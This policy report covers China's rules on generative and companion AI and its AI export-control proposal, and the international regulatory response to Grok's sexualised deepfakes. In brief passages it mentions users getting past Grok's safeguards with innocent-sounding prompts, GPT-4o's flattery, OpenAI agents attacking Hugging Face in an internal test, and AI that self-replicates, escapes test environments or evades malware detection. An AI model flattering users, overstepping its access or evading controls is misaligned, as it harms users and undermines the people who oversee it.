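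The Interim Measures let officials inspect a service without suspecting a violation. During an inspection, the company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, how people labelled it, and how the algorithm works, and must provide technical help. The European Commission, by contrast, has to request such information formally. Chinese officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

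### Labels on generated content

Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to put two kinds of label on what their models generate. People can see or hear explicit labels, such as a line of text beside an answer or a spoken notice in a recording. Implicit labels are in the file's metadata and identify the company that generated the content. GB 45438-2025 sets the label format and is mandatory, unlike the three recommended standards on generative AI that took effect the same year (Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026)).

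Social networks and other platforms have to look for these labels. If a picture's metadata shows that Xiaoyu made it, the platform must tell viewers that it is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the picture shows other traces of AI, the platform marks it as suspected of being AI-generated.

A user may ask for content without an explicit label, for example to use a drawing in a brochure. The company can agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling, but it must record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months.

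The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, but removing them is easy. Copying the false notice about tap water into a message would remove its metadata, as does taking a screenshot of a picture. Investigators would then depend on the company's logs to trace the text to Xiaoyu. Labels work better for honest users, who may not know that a picture is artificial.

### When a chatbot becomes a companion

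The evening character brings Xiaoyu under the measures on human-like interaction. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, an article on companion services, lists several features that count: a stable personality with a memory, a relationship that continues across conversations, comfort or affection, and attempts to make money from the user's attachment. Calling a product a work assistant doesn't exempt it, so one that remembers an employee's moods and expresses affection could be covered.

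The company needs a separate safety assessment before it adds the character. Latham & Watkins list what this has to include:

- the safeguards and the handling of training data
- how the service recognises users in extreme situations and responds in an emergency
- how many users it has, how old they are and how long they stay
- the protection of children and elderly people
- the handling of complaints
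- the repair of major safety problems

The company sends its report to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews these reports on paper every year. The company must do a new assessment if new technology significantly changes the service, the number of users passes one of the thresholds, or a risk to national security or the public interest appears. According to Mondaq, the authorities can also order one. Xiaoyu's company might need its first assessment in the eighth month, a second in the ninth because the character is popular, and a third in the eleventh for a new voice system. Before listing the app, app stores must check that the company has done its assessments.

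According to Han Kun Law Offices (2026), separate rules on ethics reviews add an expert review for certain systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health. A company that has already completed a filing that included an ethics review doesn't have to repeat the expert review.

A service that runs an AI character must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and it must let them leave. If a user types "goodbye", the character may not try to keep them talking. Infobae's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA que imitan personalidad* (2026) describes a reminder that all users get after two hours of continuous use, but Latham & Watkins list it among the measures for users who show signs of dependence. Sending the reminder to everyone would satisfy both readings.

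A company may not offer children virtual partners or relatives, and it needs a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. It must identify children and move them to a version with time limits and parental controls. It also needs separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations.

If a user seems suicidal, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects in its service agreement. This could save a life, but most alarms would be false, as with the detection of misuse. Suppose 100,000 people talk to the character in a month and 100 of them are in danger. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 90 people in danger and raise 999 false alarms. If the company called the emergency contact every time, it would reveal the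 private conversations of about eleven people who were not in danger for each person it might help. A trained person should read the flagged conversation first, though this would delay help for those in danger.

The measures also ban "excessively catering to users", emotional manipulation and encouraging dependence, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The first ban fits the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o quite well. But the measures would apply to such an update only in a service that offers continuing emotional interaction, and they don't define how much flattery is excessive. Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told the newspaper that supporting standards were still to come. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese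 standards, had expected this when the rules were still a draft, because such a general document can hardly set numerical limits.

Some companies didn't wait for such limits. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the custom agents in their chatbots Doubao and Qwen, according to Infobae. Users and the companies had created these agents, each with its own tasks, skills and manner of speaking. Many probably had nothing to do with companionship, but removing them all is easier than checking each one. Mondaq reports that some companies moved their agents to separate apps, where they could handle the new duties in one place. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October offered human-like interaction, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

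### When something goes wrong

In the tenth month, a software fault exposes the phone numbers and conversations of 1.2 million Xiaoyu users. China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, divide incidents into four levels: general, relatively major, major and especially major. A leak of more than a million people's personal information is at least relatively major, and from that level upwards a company has to report within hours:

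| Who has the incident | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The authority that oversees the infrastructure, and the police |
| A central Party or state body | 2 hours | The body's own cybersecurity office |
| Any other network operator, such as Xiaoyu's company | 4 hours | The provincial cyberspace office |

After four hours, the company may know little beyond the fact that data has leaked. It can report what it knows and add the cause later, but it must send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, which gives a developer more time to investigate but leaves officials uninformed for longer.

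The second problem that month follows an update. In one day, Xiaoyu advises 12,000 people to clean their drains with a mixture of bleach and acid, which gives off poisonous gas. The cybersecurity deadlines don't clearly apply, because nobody has attacked the system and it is otherwise running normally. The Interim Measures require reports of illegal content, but this advice may not be illegal.

The *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, dated 15 September 2025, come from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. They divide incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. They rank the severity of incidents by factors such as the importance of the service and its data and the size of business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for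 AI-service security incidents* (2025).

The guide reportedly uses four severity levels too, and calls for an immediate report if an incident occurs five times within 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users. If those figures are right, Xiaoyu's advice about drains would meet the second condition on the first day. The number of users is a practical trigger because the company can get it from its logs before it knows whether anyone was hurt. But a dangerous answer that only 50 people received would not trigger an immediate report unless the incident occurred five times within 24 hours.

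But TC260 describes its practice guides as technical documents offering practical guidance, so the company wouldn't break the law merely by missing one of these triggers. It might still follow the guide, since officials could ask after an accident why it hadn't. The binding deadlines apply to the leak, but the advice that could have poisoned someone is covered mainly by the guidance.

### Government users and internal use

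In the eleventh month, a county government asks whether Xiaoyu could answer residents' questions about permits. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main economic planning body, advise public bodies to use only filed and market-tested models for such general tasks. They also advise counties to use the same models and computing resources as the government above them, so the company would probably have to sell Xiaoyu to the city or province instead.

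The guidelines treat the model as an assistant to staff. A public body should warn users of the model's limits and label its answers. To catch false answers before they reach residents, the guidelines suggest having people check them, filtering them as the model writes, or comparing the answers of several models. But having a clerk read every reply uses up much of the time the model saves, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

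After launch, the public body should monitor the system's accuracy, response times and security, audit its logs regularly and report incidents. It must keep state secrets out of unclassified models. The guidelines state that they are an orientation and basic reference, but also that the Interim Measures bind public bodies when they offer AI services.

The company's 300 employees also use a version of the model to draft letters and write code. The Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so this version needs no filing. Latham & Watkins think internal use and research probably also fall outside the rules on human-like interaction. Laws on data protection and cybersecurity still apply.

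Excluding models the public can't access makes sense when employees use them to draft letters, because employees can complain to their employer and the answers don't reach the public directly. It makes less sense for agents that can act on other computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the Interim Measures wouldn't cover a similar test in China as long as the public had no access to the model.

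## How does China enforce its rules and treat its most capable models?

If the company behind Xiaoyu breaks the rules, it will probably hear first from the cyberspace office of Zhejiang, its home province. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator, accepts filings and sets enforcement priorities, while provincial offices do most of the inspecting and warning. They mainly pursue illegal content, missing labels and services that haven't filed. But in October 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls aimed partly at the most capable models.

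### Who enforces the rules

The Cyberspace Administration's notice of 6 July 2026 describes several of the methods that provincial offices use. Beijing's office combines platforms' self-checks with its own patrols, automated screening and follow-up of tips. Zhejiang's office has made companies improve their moderation and repeat their tests often, which helps show whether a later change has undone a fix. Guangdong's office uses on-site inspections and summonses, and Jiangsu's has opened a special channel for complaints about AI.

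The police handle crimes such as voice-cloning fraud. The Cyberspace Administration coordinated its 2026 campaign with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has drafted rules on ethics reviews. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly decide which technologies may leave the country. If Xiaoyu helped a thief write malicious software, the Cyberspace Administration could order the company to fix the chatbot, and the police could pursue the thief. The Ministry of Commerce would be involved only if the company transferred the model abroad.

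App stores and developers do much of the routine checking. Huawei's app store now checks whether generative AI services have filed and whether they label their output. These checks help officials reach thousands of small apps they would never inspect themselves, though users can still open an unfiled service in a web browser. The developer Zhipu has built a moderation model for conversations in which the user's intention changes over several turns.

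### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The Cyberspace Administration runs a yearly series of campaigns called Qinglang, or "clear and bright", in which local offices and platforms prioritise a short list of problems for a few months. The 2025 campaign against AI misuse had two phases, according to Mondaq's review of Chinese AI governance that year, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The first covered unfiled models, illicit tools and tutorials, and companies' handling of training data, moderation and labels. The second covered uses of AI such as spreading rumours, impersonating others and running crowds of fake commenters. The authorities dealt with more than 3,500 products in the first phase, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

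The regulator announced the next campaign, planned to last four months, on 30 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). By 6 July, the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and 26,000 accounts. It had also removed over six million items of content, 1,300 listings for AI goods and nine open-source datasets. By 2 September, the second phase had dealt with another 2,400 websites and apps, 49,000 accounts and 5.61 million items, according to *陸網信辦再整頓AI亂象！魔改西遊記還造假災難…4.9萬帳號遭查* from Taiwan's United Daily News group (聯合新聞網).

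Some English reports make the first phase sound more drastic than it may have been. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026), for example, reports that the authorities removed the 14,000 products and suspended the 26,000 accounts. The Chinese notice uses *chuzhi* ("dealt with") for both, a broader word that can cover a warning or a temporary restriction as well as a closure. The notice doesn't give the number of accounts that received each.

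The number of products is also hard to interpret, because an agent, which may be a character that one user created in an afternoon, can count as much as an app with millions of users. At the end of June, only 1,586 services and applications nationwide had completed a filing or registration, about a ninth of the 14,000 products the campaign had dealt with, so many of the 14,000 were probably unfiled products or custom agents inside larger apps. Agents may also have made up most of the 2025 total. Platforms in Shanghai alone had taken more than 2,700 agents offline by June 2025, according to Mondaq, which would be about three quarters of the national total of 3,500 if that total included them.

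The totals also combine very different offences. In the second phase, the regulator's examples included invented footage of disasters and rescues, which could mislead people in an emergency, and AI versions of *Journey to the West* that changed the classic novel's characters. A count of 5.61 million items doesn't show how many were dangerous, how many merely offended official taste and how many were political speech.

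The campaigns show that the regulator can get platforms to act on a large scale within weeks, but not whether misuse fell. The fourfold rise in products from 2025 to 2026 could reflect more misuse, more AI products, better detection or a wider definition. Telling these apart would require the regulator to publish how many products it had checked, or to take random samples before and after a campaign. Local officials may also have reason to report large numbers, since that is the easiest way to demonstrate a campaign's success.

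### The summons of Zhumengdao

Zhumengdao is a companion app in which users talk to fictional characters. In June 2025, the Shanghai cyberspace office summoned the company that runs it because conversations with the characters had produced vulgar content. The office was particularly concerned about harm to children. It told the company to correct the problem immediately, improve its content review and protect minors better.

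A summons, or *yuetan*, is a meeting at which a regulator confronts a company with its failings and tells it what to change. It is quick because officials don't have to set a fine or go to court first, and publicity puts more pressure on the company. But outsiders get little information for judging the result. Shanghai officials didn't say in their brief announcement how many users had received such content or how the repair would be tested.

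The rules on human-like interaction didn't exist yet, so the office had to rely on the general duties in the Interim Measures. The Measures set no fines and refer to the penalties in other laws. If those laws provide no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order corrections. In those cases, they can also suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Since July 2026, officials have also been able to ask a company like the one behind Zhumengdao for the safety assessment that the newer rules require.

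Other cases had milder or harsher outcomes. In April 2026, the authorities found that three ByteDance products weren't labelling AI content properly: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. The local office summoned the operators, warned them, ordered corrections and disciplined the people responsible, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. In Guangdong, the regulator removed an AI app that had generated indecent audio and text. Inspectors who visited the company found inadequate moderation, no system for managing cybersecurity and no emergency plan, as MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025) reports.

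None of these accounts mentions a fine. The threat of losing an app probably deters a company as large as ByteDance more than any fine the office could impose. Officials can also act without first establishing how much harm the app did, but a company can't easily predict whether the same fault will bring a warning or a removal.

### How far does the system cover dangerous capabilities?

According to Mondaq, penalties across China have mostly been for content and filing violations. Officials can find vulgar dialogue or a missing label by using the product. It takes specialists to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a model that passes the content tests may still be able to.

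The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which TC260 and other Chinese bodies published in September 2025, discusses the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and the risk of losing control of AI. It suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. But the framework is guidance, so a developer that never tests its model for help with biological weapons doesn't break the law by ignoring it.

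China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks. Ministries could later base stricter rules on it, but it doesn't specify which capabilities developers should test or what they should do if the results are alarming.

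More specific requirements for agents may be coming. 国家标准委 (2026), the national standards agency, ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, including one on basic safety requirements for agent applications. Unlike the framework, a mandatory standard would bind companies, though its scope will depend on the text.

For now, oversight in China depends heavily on developers' own promises and tests. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, promising to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about risks. Zhipu had also joined an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework for severe risks. However, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies, none of which is Chinese. Outsiders therefore have less to hold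 Chinese developers to, even if some do more than they publish.

Some Chinese researchers test for severe dangers. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested Chinese and foreign models for cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that none had crossed the "red lines" it had set itself, though some had passed a lower warning level. These results are now old. According to the regulator's July notice, the developer MiniMax detects and blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software. This monitors a dangerous use after release, but the notice gives no figures on how well it works.

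The Commerce Ministry was more explicit in October 2026. Its spokesperson warned that AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry aims to keep AI "under human control". However, the ministry was explaining proposed controls on technology leaving China, not rules for models used inside the country.

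### The export-control proposal

On 16 October 2026, the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI: six would fall under a ban and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The main AI entries, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describe them, are:

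| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it is effective enough and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Ban |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
| Very accurate systems for detecting fakes in data that crosses China's borders | Ban |
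| Core technology of frontier models | Licence |
| Models trained on "important data" | Licence, with exceptions |
| AI that helps find software flaws | Licence |
| Leading agents, AI chip designs and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors | Licence |

Core data is information whose leak could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or society. Important data is less sensitive. A model trained on either can itself come under control, even if the training data stays in China. A model trained on important data could fall outside this entry if the data were lawfully public. It could also do so if the data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material, the model didn't reproduce it and the developer met some further conditions. If officials measured that share in tokens, the limit for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would be 30 billion.

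The core technology of a frontier model includes its parameters, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for training it or making it run faster. A model counts as a frontier model if it meets any of three criteria.

The first is training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold California uses. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26.

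The second is a size of at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had reached it, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A parameter test catches models that a compute test misses because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token. Take a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses 95 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, counting only the active parameters, training takes

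6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about a sixth of the compute threshold, although the model exceeds the parameter threshold by 20%. A developer could stay under the parameter threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which might be just as capable.

The third test makes that harder. It covers models at a "global leading level", meaning the top ten in public evaluations by major testing bodies or industrial platforms. The rankings can concern overall performance, special skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities, and the draft doesn't specify which rankings count. Colville points out that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was then the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. If officials accept that ranking, popularity alone could bring a model under control. Read literally, the test could also cover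 a model because it ranks among the ten safest.

### Selling access or handing over the model

The same model can need a licence or be free of one depending on how it reaches a foreign customer. The Commerce Ministry, in its published answers to reporters, explained that what matters is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. For a model in the licence category, this gives the following results:

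| How the model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's computers | An export that needs a licence |
| As a new open-weight release | An export, with an automatic licence |

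A Brazilian bank that uses Kimi K3 through an API receives the model's answers, while the developer keeps the parameters. If the bank installs the model in its own data centre, it holds the parameters and could copy or study them. The distinction makes some sense for safety, because a developer that keeps the model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. But an attacker may need only the answers. The GTG-1002 group, for example, used Claude without ever obtaining its parameters.

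China's proposal exempts API access to restricted models, which avoids the legal question of whether a chat is an export. The US Commerce Department took almost the opposite position in its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which restricted use of the models. The Chinese ministry's explanation doesn't extend the exemption to banned technologies, so a Chinese company may not be allowed to sell foreigners online access to a banned malware generator.

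The treatment of lightweight versions fits the principle less neatly, since their parameters do leave China. Colville suggests the ministry may mean compressed models that run on laptops or small office servers. If so, it probably considers them less sensitive, but it's unclear whether it would say the same of a capable compressed model.

### Registration now, licences later

Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, although the proposed bans and licences aren't yet in force. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad or lets the technology's owner come under foreign control. The ministry can require registration in other cases too. The requirement also covers exports that had started but weren't complete on 16 October.

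The third trigger recalls the case of Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk thinks the new rules would let officials control similar sales as technology exports, even if the company had moved its headquarters.

Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and a registration isn't an approval. According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), they mainly have to name the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. Registration therefore doesn't seem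 to have delayed these two prominent companies for long.

Automatic licences could take longer than the ministry promises. It says companies can export almost as soon as they report, but Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days.

The public comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries don't appear to have adopted the changes by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls them a proposal. The thresholds could change before the final version.

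### Safety or industrial advantage?

The ministry presents the proposal as a safety measure. The strongest evidence for this is the ban on AI that writes malicious code. According to Colville, the ban also covers abilities such as self-replication and escaping from a test environment. A state that feared such tools would want to keep them from criminals and hostile groups. The United States gave a similar reason for using export controls four months earlier.

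Other parts look more like protection for Chinese industry. The same announcement covers solar panels and gene therapies as well as AI. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors describes all three as sectors "where China holds a growing edge" in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A top-ten place for training efficiency makes a model commercially valuable but is little evidence of how dangerous it is. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) give two reasons for such updates, protecting national security and keeping core technologies from leaving the country.

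Officials may not see these aims as separate. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property affects national security. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, offers a third explanation, which is that China may be responding to Western governments' demands for control over important technologies.

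The promise of automatic licences for open-weight releases is hard to explain if the government's main concern is either misuse or the loss of technology. A ministry worried mainly about misuse would examine these releases most closely, because nobody can reliably recall them, and one worried mainly about losing technology would be unlikely to approve them automatically. The promise makes more sense if the government wants Chinese models to spread but also wants to know what is leaving the country and be able to stop it. Colville thinks monitoring is the priority for now, but warns that the ministries could later use the licences to delay or block releases.

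Officials' decisions on applications will be better evidence of how the controls work than the ministry's explanation. If officials ask for tests of cyber and biological capabilities and refuse models that fail, the controls will work partly as safety regulation. The current registration form, however, mainly covers the buyer, the use and the price.

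## How do other countries act on models developed abroad?

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models. Their banks, hospitals and citizens use models from the United States or China. Their officials usually have little influence over how developers test or repair these models, or over whether the models stay available, as foreign customers of Fable 5 found in June 2026.

Governments can still act when a foreign model or its output reaches their territory. A data-protection authority can restrict what a foreign company does with residents' personal data. An online-safety regulator can require a social network to deal with illegal AI-generated images, wherever the model runs. A ministry can order internet providers to block a service. A few countries also have AI laws that apply to foreign developers. Governments also run institutes that test models, often only with the developer's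 consent, and they negotiate with the countries where developers are based.

In January 2026, regulators in Asia, Europe and North America used several of these powers in response to the same fault in the chatbot Grok.

### What Grok did

Grok comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become part of his company SpaceX and now calls itself SpaceXAI. Its sister company X Corp. runs the social network X. The fullest official account of the case is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It describes three ways people could use the chatbot: Grok's own app and website, a chat window inside X, and the @Grok account, which replied to posts on X. Anything @Grok produced in a public thread was public by default.

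On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. Within days, users were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The companies said that these users had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports gave a figure of 1.8 million for a similar period. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the number, but noted that the companies didn't deny that such images were on their services.

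xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks before all this and rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk. It hadn't assessed the @Grok account separately, because it regarded the account as another way to reach existing functions. The commissioner disagreed, since an image made in the separate app stayed private unless the user shared it, while @Grok posted its images where anyone in the thread could see them.

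The companies said they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January, xAI stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people and limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. It extended the restriction on sexualised images to the other two routes on 14 January.

X Corp. told the commissioner in March that these steps had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but didn't give the starting number. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found that the share of images in its samples showing people in minimal clothing fell from over half around the new year to nearly 10% by mid-January. The two figures aren't comparable, because the second also counts images that break no rule. Reuters journalists later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of real people after the changes.

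### Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to suspend access to Grok. Its communication ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that requires private online services to ensure their systems don't contain or spread prohibited content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent formal notices to the companies behind Grok on 3 and 8 January, demanding safeguards to stop it from producing illegal content. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reports that X Corp.'s replies relied mainly on users to report offending images. The MCMC objected that this did not address the risks in the tool's design, and it blocked Grok on 11 January.

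The blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia were short. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after officials sought explanations and commitments from X at a meeting (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). Indonesia announced around 1 February that it was restoring access on conditions, after X Corp. promised improvements in writing. The Philippines had also restored access by late January, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

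Blocking gave these governments leverage within days. But it is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved, because xAI had begun restricting @Grok before either block and was under pressure from many countries at once. There was also little public evidence to support ending the blocks. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) notes that the MCMC didn't specify which measures the company had taken. Indonesia's ministry said only that the measures were "layered" and that it would keep verifying them.

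A block also stops everyone in the country from using Grok for harmless purposes, and it only partly protects residents. During those three weeks, a man in Texas could still have used Grok to edit a photograph of a woman in Jakarta and posted it where people in other countries could see it.

### Britain's Online Safety Act and its gap

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It is examining whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it swiftly once they know about it.

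The UK's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that a chatbot can fall outside all of these categories, and that an image it makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or other users can see it. Suppose someone asks Grok to edit a photo of a colleague to show them in a transparent bikini. If @Grok posts the picture in a thread on X, the Act's duties on illegal content apply. If the user makes the same picture in the separate Grok app and keeps it, those duties don't apply, but the user may still have committed a crime, because creating or requesting such an image without consent has been an offence in itself since 6 February 2026.

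Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, but it still got some changes by talking to SpaceXAI. According to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothes in that app. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images there, and kept its companion characters from having sexually explicit conversations with them. The law didn't require these changes, so it is unclear what Ofcom could do if the company reversed them.

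The case against X was still open in early December, almost eleven months after it began, and Ofcom hadn't issued even a provisional decision. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. It had found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X, but X had fixed this fault, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), if the regulator finds a breach, it can fine the company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For serious continuing breaches, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site, though the legal threshold for this is high.

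Ofcom's procedure is much slower than a ministerial order, partly because the company has a right to see the evidence and answer it. Ofcom also points out that blocking a social network would affect free expression. The procedure protects X's users from a hasty block, but the people in the pictures have waited almost a year to learn whether X broke the law.

### The European case against X

The European Commission could have examined Grok's model under the AI Act, but its powers to enforce the Act on such models didn't begin until August. In January it instead used the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on very large online platforms. It first ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. It opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

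Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. It must also send the European Commission a separate assessment before adding functions that would critically change those risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the investigation will cover both duties.

A central question is whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X could answer that a different company runs the @Grok account and the separate app, and that the "Edit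 Image" button sent people to Grok's own website. That answer seems weak for @Grok, whose images appeared directly on X.

The Commission still hadn't decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. In an earlier case, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It later accepted X's plan to correct some of the breaches, which gave the company another six months (The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*). At the same pace, a fine over Grok would come in early 2028. The US government has joined Musk's attempt to overturn the €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, so a regulator that fines a foreign company may also face opposition from that company's government.

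EU legislators moved faster than the investigation. They amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban took effect in early December 2026. Infostart's *Hivatalosan vége a digitális vetkőztetésnek* (2026) reports that companies may no longer sell, launch or use such systems in the EU. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep apps of this kind away from users. Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps* notes that the requests don't accuse the three companies of a breach. Asking them makes sense because a small foreign developer may ignore the Commission but still needs an app store. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it hadn't yet enforced the existing one.

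### Canada's findings on consent

Canada's privacy commissioner opened his case on 15 January and published his findings on 11 June. Canadian privacy law applies to foreign companies with a real and substantial connection to the country, and X had about 8.8 million daily users there.

The commissioner reasoned that a sexualised image of a recognisable person is that person's personal information, even though it is false. Because the information is sensitive and can do serious harm, a company needs the person's express consent to produce it. xAI and X Corp. had no procedure for getting consent. They replied that users bore the main responsibility, since users chose the photographs and typed the requests. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

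Canada's privacy commissioner advised the companies behind Grok to suspend its image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, saying that new filters and limits on non-paying users made a suspension unnecessary, but they agreed to yearly independent audits and regular checks for images that get past the safeguards. The commissioner can't enforce any of these measures, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), and he has asked for the power to issue orders and fines.

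| Authority | Law | First steps in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia (MCMC) | Communications law | Notice on 3 January, block on 11 January | Block lifted on 23 January |
| Indonesia (communication ministry) | Regulation on online services | Block on 10 January | Access restored on conditions around 1 February |
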